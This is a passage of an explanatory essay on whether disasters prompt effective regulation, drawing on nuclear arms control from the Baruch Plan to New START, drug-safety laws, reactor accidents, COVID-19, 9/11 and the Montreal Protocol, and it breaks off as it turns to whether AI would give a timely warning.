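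The consultants did not think inspection would be enough. If each country ran its own plants, inspectors would have to guess whether it wanted the material for electricity or for bombs. The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own all uranium mines and run every plant that made material usable in bombs. A government that opened its own such plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever purpose it claimed. Oppenheimer had the idea of starting with the mines, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, a weapons plant at Oak Ridge.

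Countries could still build power stations, but the Authority would supply the fuel and inspect the stations. The Authority would also spread its own plants around the world, so that if the arrangement collapsed and each government seized the plants on its territory, no country would have a great advantage.

The consultants wanted to make reactor fuel safe to hand out by "denaturing" it, which meant mixing in another form of the same element that would make it unusable in bombs. They admitted that a country with enough skill and equipment could reverse this. Other scientists soon said, correctly, that the idea was impractical. The report left open when the United States would stop making bombs, and whether it would destroy its existing ones or give them to the United Nations.

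### Who would disarm first?

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservative voters trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote their plan, leaving most mining and refining to private companies. He also demanded swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, for any country that broke the rules, and wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing such punishment.

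Baruch emphasized punishment because he thought people had always used weapons despite fearing them. In his speech of 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reprints, he warned that "terror is not enough to inhibit the use of the atomic bomb". Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different plan.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
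| First step | A survey of resources, including Soviet uranium | A ban on making and using atomic bombs |
| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up once international control is working | Their owners destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment | The United Nations punishes countries that break the rules | Each country punishes violations under its own laws |
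| Security Council veto | Does not apply | Applies |

The order of the steps mattered most. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable from Australia's foreign minister, quotes Baruch's terms, under which the United States would stop making bombs only after a system of control was in "effective operation". Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and the secrecy of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing. If the Americans then withdrew, they would keep their bombs and know where to find Soviet uranium.

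Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, long before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own, as it was.

In public, Baruch argued mostly about the veto. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called his position "unrealistic". Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could stop it only by threatening war, which they could do despite a veto. But Baruch had told Americans that the point was vital, so he had little room to compromise.

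Neither side changed its position in the next six months, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed because it could not work without the Soviet Union.

### How a radical idea gained support and lost it

The United Nations Charter gave no international body anything like the powers that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed. Zaidi and Dafoe are amazed that the idea got as far as it did. They think it became respectable because many people expected atomic bombs to wipe out cities in the next war, and because the last war had discredited normal politics. Governments were also already creating new international bodies, and the atomic scientists, whom the public admired, campaigned hard for control.

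This support was weaker than it looked. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans told pollsters that they didn't want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought other countries would soon have one. By June 1946, ten months after "the first shock of horror", The Spectator (1946) was already discussing how to keep the question before the public. Several powerful supporters had backed control only as long as the United States had to give up nothing. Truman lost interest by mid-1946, when he decided that concessions would not restrain the Soviet Union.

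Secrecy did much to undermine international control of the bomb. General Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build one. Bush, Conant and Szilard expected it much sooner, but secrecy rules made it hard for them to argue with him, and Truman believed Groves. Politicians who expected the United States to be the only country with the bomb for a generation had little reason to give it up. In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring in North America frightened the public, and support for international control fell sharply.

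Even the armed forces didn't know how many bombs the country had. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when he learned how few there were.

### Could Stalin have agreed?

Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks had several reasons to fail, each sufficient on its own, so better diplomacy would probably not have saved them. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and would not tolerate foreign inspectors. Any inspection thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would have shown them which Soviet sites to attack. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

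Historians disagree about how seriously either side took the negotiations. The US House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study from the early 1970s, calls the plan "an early, serious attempt" at control. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Shane Maddock's view that Baruch designed it as propaganda. On the Soviet side, documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely, though they didn't necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

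Some historians think an agreement to control the bomb would have had a better chance in different circumstances. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Others wonder whether Roosevelt should have followed Bohr's advice and approached Stalin before the bomb existed. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so approaching him would have given away little, and it might have reduced his suspicion. But it would not have removed his reasons for wanting a bomb, and Zaidi and Dafoe are probably right that an agreement needed a very different Soviet Union or much less rivalry in Europe.

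### From seven bombs to sixty thousand

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American planners. A committee of scientists under Oppenheimer advised against rushing to build the more powerful hydrogen bomb in response, but Truman ordered the work to go ahead, and the United States tested one in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion, and in November 1955 it tested a full hydrogen bomb. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

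The figures below up to 1959 come from Zaidi and Dafoe, and the later ones are common estimates.

| Year | American and Soviet nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 1946 | About 7, all American |
| 1947 | 13, all American |
| 1948 | About 50, all American |
| 1949 | More than 100, nearly all American |
| 1959 | More than 10,000 |
| 1986 | About 63,000 |
| 2026 | About 8,000, not counting retired weapons |

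Rivalry within each country added to the rivalry between them. In 1949 American admirals told Congress that the air force's plan for an atomic blitz was immoral and would not win a war. They wanted the navy to make its own atomic strikes from aircraft carriers.

Part of the plans for control survived. The United Nations dissolved its atomic commission in 1952, but governments founded the much weaker IAEA in 1957, as the LessWrong post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* recounts. Los Alamos National Laboratory traces part of today's nuclear safeguards system to Baruch's proposal. But the IAEA owned no mines, and the nuclear powers kept their bombs.

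### After the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for almost two weeks the two countries were close to war. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

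During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to encode, send and translate. Khrushchev had his final acceptance read out on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline, which opened that August. Within a year of the crisis, they had fixed a specific fault it had exposed. The hotline was cheap and didn't require either side to give up weapons.

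On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis had made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to reach an agreement, but negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958. Much of the pressure for a ban came from public fear of fallout, which grew after the Castle Bravo test of 1954.

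The talks had stalled over underground tests, which can look like small earthquakes on distant instruments. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty avoided this dispute by leaving out underground tests. It greatly reduced fallout, but it didn't stop the arms race, and the United States carried out more than half of its nuclear tests after signing it. The scare had helped the two sides accept the easiest part of an existing proposal.

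### A treaty both superpowers wanted

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had a different origin. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and the Chinese test of 1964 made this easier to believe. The two superpowers agreed about little, but neither wanted more nuclear powers. The Soviet Union especially feared a West German bomb, and it objected to an American plan for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and German sailors among the crews. Once the United States dropped the plan, the two governments were able to present identical draft treaties in August 1967.

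Boudreaux and colleagues, as reported by Hatz, explain this success by contrasting it with the failure of the Baruch Plan. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb. By the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and both gained from keeping the bomb away from everyone else. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the leading powers will make a similar agreement on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

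The Non-Proliferation Treaty's main burden fell on countries without the bomb, which helps explain why the superpowers supported it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, along with American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own bombs.

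### The end of New START

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first limits on long-range nuclear weapons. The last treaty of this kind, New START, took effect in 2011. It allowed each side to deploy 1,550 warheads and 700 missiles and bombers to carry them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and stopped sharing data, though American officials found no large breach of the limits.

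New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, and President Trump had called this a "good idea". But Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that the United States never formally replied. Trump wanted a new and better treaty, and American officials wanted to deal with China's growing arsenal too. China refuses to negotiate over its arsenal because the American and Russian ones are much larger. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites an American estimate that China has a little over 600 warheads and will have 1,000 by 2030.

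After the treaty expired, Russia said it would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. The Federation of American Scientists calculates that the two arsenals could nearly double if both countries loaded as many warheads as their missiles and bombers can carry. The federation thinks this is highly unlikely, but bombers could take on hundreds of weapons within days or weeks.

In September the Kremlin said talks on a new treaty should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Trump, Putin and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no negotiations on reducing their arsenals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release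 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### What the shock changed

Hiroshima changed what governments were willing to discuss. In 1944 Bohr came under suspicion for his advice, but within a year of the bombing the United States offered to put the most dangerous parts of its atomic industry under international control. This gives some support to the descriptive claim that societies act on a great danger only after a disaster. But hardly anyone had known before August 1945 that the bomb existed, so learning of it may have mattered as much as the deaths. A public demonstration in a desert, as the Franck Report proposed, might have had some of the same effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the claim less well, because no new disaster came before it.

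There is much less support for the causal claim that a disaster produces the right action. Hiroshima convinced Oppenheimer that no country should control such weapons alone, but it also convinced Stalin that he needed the bomb, and he sped up his own programme. Britain restarted the programme it had merged into the Manhattan Project. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its nuclear plants destroyed by American atomic bombs.

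The shock of Hiroshima may have done more to prevent the use of nuclear weapons than to limit their number. The memory of the victims probably helped create the taboo against using the bomb, but the taboo took time to form. In a 1947 poll, most Americans were still willing to start an atomic war.

A partial ban on testing came 18 years after Hiroshima, the Non-Proliferation Treaty after 23 and the first limits on long-range weapons after almost 27. This record does little to support the practical claim that people must wait for a disaster, though it is a good reason to prepare for one. Zaidi and Dafoe think that wartime secrecy delayed serious work on international control, and that the plans of 1945 and 1946 were often badly thought out as a result. Negotiators had already spent more than four years on the test ban when the Cuban missile crisis made their leaders more willing to sign one.

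## Do disasters lead to new rules, and do societies ever act without one?

Nuclear weapons are a hard test for the idea that governments learn from disasters, because each nuclear power feared what its rivals would do if it disarmed. When governments dealt with poisonous medicines, badly run reactors and gases that destroy the ozone layer, they had much less reason to fear that safety measures would make them lose a war.

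### Why a list of disasters and laws proves little

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) calls it a commonplace among scholars that new regulation follows crises, tragedies or scandals. In the usual account, a dramatic event shows the public what can happen in an unregulated market, and the outcry pushes politicians to act. Examples are easy to find, but on their own they are weak evidence that disasters cause regulation. Suppose a country has a serious accident in nine years out of ten, and its parliament passes one safety law every year regardless. Nine in ten of those laws would be passed in a year with an accident, even though the accidents had no effect on them.

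Scholars also count very different things as the critical event. Carpenter and Sin mention both the gas leak at Bhopal in India and Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, a novel about Chicago's meatpacking industry that made it easier to pass the American food and drug law of 1906. The novel described harm that was already happening but caused none itself, so counting it as a trigger means accepting that a book can prompt new rules, as a disaster can.

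A fairer test includes disasters that led to little, and dangers that people dealt with before a disaster.

| | Effective action | Little, disputed or misdirected action |
|---|---|---|
| Many people died or were injured first | American drug laws of 1938 and 1962; the treaty on reporting nuclear accidents after Chernobyl | The unfinished pandemic agreement after COVID-19; parts of the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 |
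| No mass-casualty disaster came first | American reactor rules after Three Mile Island; the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer; the Asilomar rules for genetic research; the ban on blinding lasers; the year 2000 computer repairs | Climate policy in the decades after scientists' first warnings |

The cases in the table aren't a random sample, so they don't show how often each outcome happens. But even one sound case of effective action without a disaster would disprove the claim that societies act only after disasters. The claim that disasters produce the right action would be doubtful if serious disasters often led to little action or the wrong action.

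### How an event changes what governments discuss

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials and lobbyists in Washington in the 1970s to find out why some subjects suddenly get attention. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he described three largely separate processes. Officials notice problems, specialists work on proposals, and the political mood changes with elections and public opinion. When all three come together, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly. A disaster can make a problem urgent, but someone still has to supply the proposal. Kingdon found that advocates often kept a favourite solution ready for years while they waited for a problem to attach it to.

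Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, gave the term "focusing event" a stricter meaning. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must do harm or suggest that worse harm is possible, and the harm must fall on a particular place or group. The public and officials must also learn of it at almost the same time, which leaves officials and companies little chance to manage the news.

In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He used testimony before congressional committees as one of his main sources, to see whether witnesses talked about different things after an event. Birkland (1998) reports in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that most focusing events change the dominant issues in their field. Interest groups often try to widen or contain the discussion afterwards.

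The results varied with who was already working on the danger. Seismologists and engineers used earthquakes to argue for research and safer buildings. No comparable group of experts pressed Congress about hurricanes, so the discussion after them was mostly about relief. After oil spills, environmental groups opposed the industry. Congress had been arguing about oil-spill liability for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, and it passed a law in August 1990. After nuclear accidents, organised groups on both sides also fought over what each accident meant.

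Birkland's work is good evidence that disasters change what politicians talk about, but weaker evidence that they change what governments do, because a committee can hear a lot of testimony without passing any legislation.

### Do worse disasters lead to better policy?

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, examined whether disasters affected policy in 85 countries. Under a 2005 United Nations plan, governments scored themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities that reduce the risk from natural hazards, such as early warning and public education. The researchers checked whether average scores improved more between 2007–11 and 2011–15 in countries that had suffered unusually frequent or severe disasters in the first period.

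About three-quarters of the countries reported some progress, but those with worse disasters than usual tended to report slightly less of it. The relationship was very weak whether disasters were measured by deaths, people affected, economic losses or the number of events, and allowing for national income and starting scores made no difference. In Australia, for example, deaths from natural hazards were almost three times the long-term average, and in Canada they were less than half of it, but neither country's score changed much.

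Governments scored themselves, and Nohrstedt and colleagues closely checked the scores for only two countries. A disaster might even lower a score by making officials more honest about weaknesses. Floods and storms are also familiar dangers, so a government may learn little from one more bad year, whereas the first disaster from a new medicine can reveal a gap in the law that few people knew about. An average can also hide individual successes. Chile reported one of the largest improvements after an unusually deadly period, while Japan reported almost none after deaths rose to more than three times their usual level.

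Even with these limits, the study seriously weakens the claim that disasters cause better policy, because if they reliably did, some sign of it should appear across 85 countries.

### A poison that was legal to sell

The American drug law of 1938 is one of the clearest cases of a disaster leading to good rules. By the early 1930s, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to replace the 1906 law, which had large gaps. To show these gaps, FDA officials exhibited harmful products that companies could legally sell, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a radium tonic that killed its users slowly. A reporter called the exhibition "The American Chamber of Horrors". The replacement bill still stalled in Congress for five years, according to *Part II*, a chapter in the FDA's history of itself.

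In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for infections. The company's chief chemist found that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company tested the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. A few simple animal experiments or a search of the medical journals would have revealed that it was poisonous. The company sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" that September.

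The elixir killed 105 patients in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the remaining supply, and they and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The FDA had the authority to seize it only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol, and the company could have legally sold the same liquid as a "solution".

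Roosevelt signed the new act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. Ballentine thinks the poisonings hastened a law that was already close to passing, since most of the arguments over it had ended by 1937. The poisonings also led Congress to strengthen the law by adding a requirement that companies show the FDA a new drug was safe before selling it.

The products in the exhibition had hurt people too, but separately and over years. The elixir killed more than a hundred people in about two months, and chemists quickly identified the ingredient responsible. The FDA also had a bill in Congress that the new section could be added to. Without the bill or a known cause, the same number of deaths might have led to much less change.

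### Thalidomide and the bill that was losing momentum

The 1938 law later protected Americans from most of a much larger disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957, became a popular treatment for morning sickness. In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned its maker that the drug seemed to cause severe malformations in babies. By then companies were selling it in dozens of countries, and it caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide.

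In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a physician at the FDA, refused to approve thalidomide because the evidence of safety was inadequate. But the law let companies distribute unapproved drugs for trials with hardly any supervision. Tantibanchachai reports in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* that the American company seeking approval had distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 physicians, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant, and 17 had babies with deformities.

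Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because he thought medicines cost too much and their advertising was misleading. His bill was losing momentum, so in July 1962 he alerted the press to thalidomide. He then added provisions drafted by the FDA to prevent another disaster like it. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* reports that both houses of Congress passed the bill unanimously on 2 October, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

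The best-known new requirement was that companies prove their drugs were effective as well as safe. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so the disaster had helped to pass a solution to a different problem, much as one would expect from Kingdon's account.

People disagree about whether the 1962 law was wholly good. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs of one standard type a year before the law and 15.7 a year in the decade after it. Some of the missing drugs were presumably useless, and the new test was meant to keep those out, but others might have helped patients. Critics also argued that the extra testing raised the price of medicines, which Kefauver had originally set out to lower.

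### Two reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Instruments in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, so the operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency water. Part of the reactor's core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates that about two million people nearby received an average of one millirem of extra radiation, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Studies found no detectable effect on anyone's health.

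Even so, the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* says that the accident affected nuclear regulation more than any other single event. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* lists the changes. The Commission tightened its requirements for plant equipment and operator training, made plants rehearse emergencies several times a year, and expanded its existing inspector programme so that at least two inspectors worked full time at each plant. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police its members. There were clearly many changes, but the NRC is partly judging its own work when it concludes that they made reactors much safer.

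Three Mile Island was a focusing event, but it was a wake-up catastrophe only if a ruined reactor and a frightened public count as grave harm. It had so much effect partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already existed and had inspectors and legal powers. It could change many of its rules without waiting for Congress, whereas in 1937 the FDA had needed a new law.

Chernobyl was far worse. A reactor at the plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and about 30 workers and firefighters died within months. Estimates of later cancer deaths range from thousands to tens of thousands. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout two days later.

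Governments corrected that fault quickly. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident obliges a country to tell others at once about an accident that could send dangerous radioactive material across a border. Governments adopted it on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it took effect a month later. It has 136 parties, according to the OECD-NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. Governments also adopted a convention on helping one another in a nuclear emergency at the same time. Brazil was the first to need that one, after a radiological accident at Goiânia in 1987.

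A treaty on the safety of the reactors themselves took much longer. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1998), experts started drafting the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1992, countries signed it in 1994, and it took effect in October 1996, more than ten years after Chernobyl. Each country reports on what it has done, and the others review the report at meetings held at least every three years, but the convention contains no detailed technical standards. As with the hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, governments agreed within months to tell one another about accidents, but they needed years to agree on even mild supervision of one another's plants.

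### Fifteen million deaths and an unfinished treaty

If the number of deaths determined the response, COVID-19 should have produced a stronger one than any of these accidents. The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have without the pandemic. The astronomer Martin Rees, in his preface to *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), wrote that COVID-19 "must act as a wake-up call". He also gave a reason why it might not: unless voters demand it, politicians have little incentive to deal with global threats that may arrive only after they have left office.

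Governments began negotiating a pandemic agreement in late 2021, and the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted it on 20 May 2025. Negotiators left the hardest part for an annex on how countries share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and what they receive in return. The agreement is still not in force, and Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that governments cannot put it into effect without the annex.

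African countries and several others insist that sharing vaccines must carry the same weight as sharing the pathogens used to develop them. In November, Algeria's delegate rejected a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience". African governments want samples and data to stay in the countries or regions they come from, and want drug makers to sign contracts before using them. Others argue that manufacturers may get the genetic sequences anyway. Pakistan's delegate answered that finding data somewhere is not the same as getting it quickly, lawfully and traceably, and that countries will share more confidently when they can see what they get in return.

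Even the definitions are difficult. Countries held talks in September over what should count as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After two more weeks of negotiation in November, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The countries now aim to finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026), more than seven years after the pandemic began.

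Governments paid for COVID-19 vaccines at record speed, and in 2024 they strengthened the existing international rules on health emergencies. But the main treaty prompted by the pandemic, which killed millions, is not yet in force. By contrast, the Three Mile Island reactor accident transformed American nuclear regulation even though it had no detectable victims.

The difference probably depends more on what each response demanded than on how shocked people were. A government can report a nuclear accident by sending a message. The pandemic annex calls for countries to give up some control over their samples, and for companies to give up some of their products. COVID-19 also went on for years, so there was no single moment when everyone was ready to act, and governments still disagree about how it started.

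### When the response misses the danger

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Congress responded quickly. Within seven weeks it passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. It created a federal agency for airport security in November 2001 and a Department of Homeland Security a year later.

Some of the response to the September 11 attacks was well aimed. The hijackers had got into the cockpits, so airlines fitted reinforced doors, which were fairly cheap. Passengers also became much more likely to fight back, without any law, because they had learned that hijackers might intend to crash the plane.

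Other measures are harder to defend. The government used the Patriot Act to justify collecting the telephone records of millions of Americans. In 2014 an official oversight board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. John Mueller and Mark Stewart calculated in 2011 that the extra spending on domestic security would be worth its cost only if it stopped more than four attacks a day of the size attempted in New York's Times Square in 2010. Their result depends on the value placed on deaths, fear and disruption, but the assumptions would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion.

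The 2003 invasion of Iraq was the largest misdirected response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. President Bush's government argued that after the attacks it could not risk Iraq giving terrorists weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had no stockpiles of such weapons, and the official commission on the attacks found no evidence that Iraq had helped carry them out. The war killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians and about 4,500 American troops, more people than the attacks did.

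Defenders of the wider response point out that officials had good reason to expect more attacks, and that nothing on the same scale has happened in the United States since. The first point is fair, but the second is weak evidence that the response worked, because nothing on that scale had happened before 2001 either.

Having proposals ready did not help after the September 11 attacks as it had in 1938. The Justice Department had wanted some of the Patriot Act's powers before the attacks, and removing Saddam Hussein had been official American policy since 1998. Fear can lead governments to adopt a bad proposal as easily as a good one if the bad one is already prepared.

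### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of governments acting in time. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. By the end of the decade the United States and a few other countries had stopped most use of CFCs in spray cans based on this theory.

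In March 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their station in Antarctica was about a third lower than in earlier decades. Nobody had predicted this, and scientists did not yet know whether CFCs were responsible. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

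Substitutes made the decision easier. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had cut back its research on them around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. Governments therefore acted before a cheap alternative existed, and the prospect of rules gave the company a reason to develop one. The Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which discouraged them from leaving the cuts to others, and it gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply.

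The ozone hole may have been a wake-up event, but Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates in Montreal did not base their decision on it, because nobody had yet explained it. They relied on models of the whole atmosphere. While they were meeting, research aircraft were still collecting the measurements that showed chlorine was to blame. The timing does suggest that the hole had some influence, since governments that had agreed on no cuts in March 1985 agreed on large ones two and a half years later. Satellite images of the hole also made an invisible problem easy to picture.

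The ozone hole helped prompt action against CFCs. Once scientists had established its cause, DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed to eliminate them. The hole was a warning rather than a catastrophe, because it revealed the danger before anyone could point to large numbers of victims. If "disaster" were stretched to include it, the descriptive claim that societies act only after disasters would mean only that people act when they notice something alarming, which hardly anyone would dispute.

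### Genes, lasers and two-digit years

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. The American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus could cause tumours in animals, and he postponed the experiment when colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Berg and other leading scientists asked researchers everywhere to pause some experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. For riskier work they wanted sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into rules in 1976.

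Asilomar is a good example of early action because nobody had fallen ill. It is less clear that it averted a disaster, since the experiments proved safer than scientists had feared and officials relaxed the rules within a few years. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering people off the agenda, which made agreement easier but left the more divisive questions to others.

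Governments banned blinding laser weapons while several countries were developing them and before any army had used them widely. The International Committee of the Red Cross brought experts together from 1989 to study the injuries such lasers would cause, and Human Rights Watch campaigned against the weapons. In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol that bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. China had recently offered such a weapon for sale, and the United States dropped its objections to a ban only weeks before the talks ended.

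Armies gave up little under the protocol, because they could keep lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and they had many other ways to disable an enemy soldier. The protocol also has no inspectors. Its success is therefore evidence that governments can ban a cruel weapon before it has many victims, but poor evidence that they would give up a weapon they thought decisive.

The year 2000 repairs were larger and much more expensive, at an estimated several hundred billion dollars worldwide. The faults were real. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the date changed, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. Even if sceptics are right that part of the money was wasted, companies and governments did act before the failures, because they believed their engineers. Unlike climate policy, the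 repairs had a deadline that nobody could postpone, and each owner who repaired a computer got most of the benefit.

### What the successful cases had in common

Five conditions recur in the successes: a clear cause, a proposal that somebody had already worked out, an affordable substitute, an organised group that wanted action, and only a few actors who had to agree.

| Case | Clear cause | Ready proposal | Affordable substitute | Organised supporters | Few actors |
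|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug law of 1938 | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol | In part | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on blinding lasers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Year 2000 repairs | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes | No |
| Pandemic agreement | In part | No | No | In part | No |

The entries are judgements, and some are debatable. The drug law is marked "in part" for a ready proposal because its most important section came after the poisonings. The Montreal Protocol is marked "in part" for a clear cause because in 1987 scientists understood the general danger from CFCs better than they understood the ozone hole. Choosing conditions after seeing which cases succeeded also risks counting only disasters that led to laws. The conditions would be more convincing if they correctly predicted the outcomes of cases that nobody had used to find them.

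These factors don't matter equally in every case. Millions of people had to repair their computers before 2000, but their large number did little harm because they did not have to agree with one another. The number of actors matters much more when each will act only if the others do. Even having few actors may not help if they are rivals and must give up something valuable, as in the first attempts to control the atomic bomb.

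The conditions also explain how quickly a government responds to a disaster better than they explain how well it responds. After 11 September 2001, the American government had ready proposals, strong public support and the power to act alone, and it used them to invade Iraq as well as to reinforce cockpit doors. The proposals it adopted often did not closely match the cause of the attacks. The commission that investigated the attacks did not report until July 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

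None of the five conditions requires anyone to die. In 1937 and 1962, deaths and injuries helped get stalled bills through Congress, and a good argument would not always have done the same. But Congress could pass those bills quickly because officials and senators had spent years preparing them. The scientists who found the ozone hole had likewise measured ozone at the same Antarctic station since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected that CFCs damaged the ozone layer.

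## Would AI give a warning in time, and would it be understood?

When British scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, governments still had time to act, and researchers found the cause within about two and a half years. People who worry about AI disagree about whether they will get a warning this useful. Some expect AI to cause several smaller disasters before it could cause a terminal one. Others expect no warning in time, or expect people to misread the warnings they get.

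### Why small failures might come first

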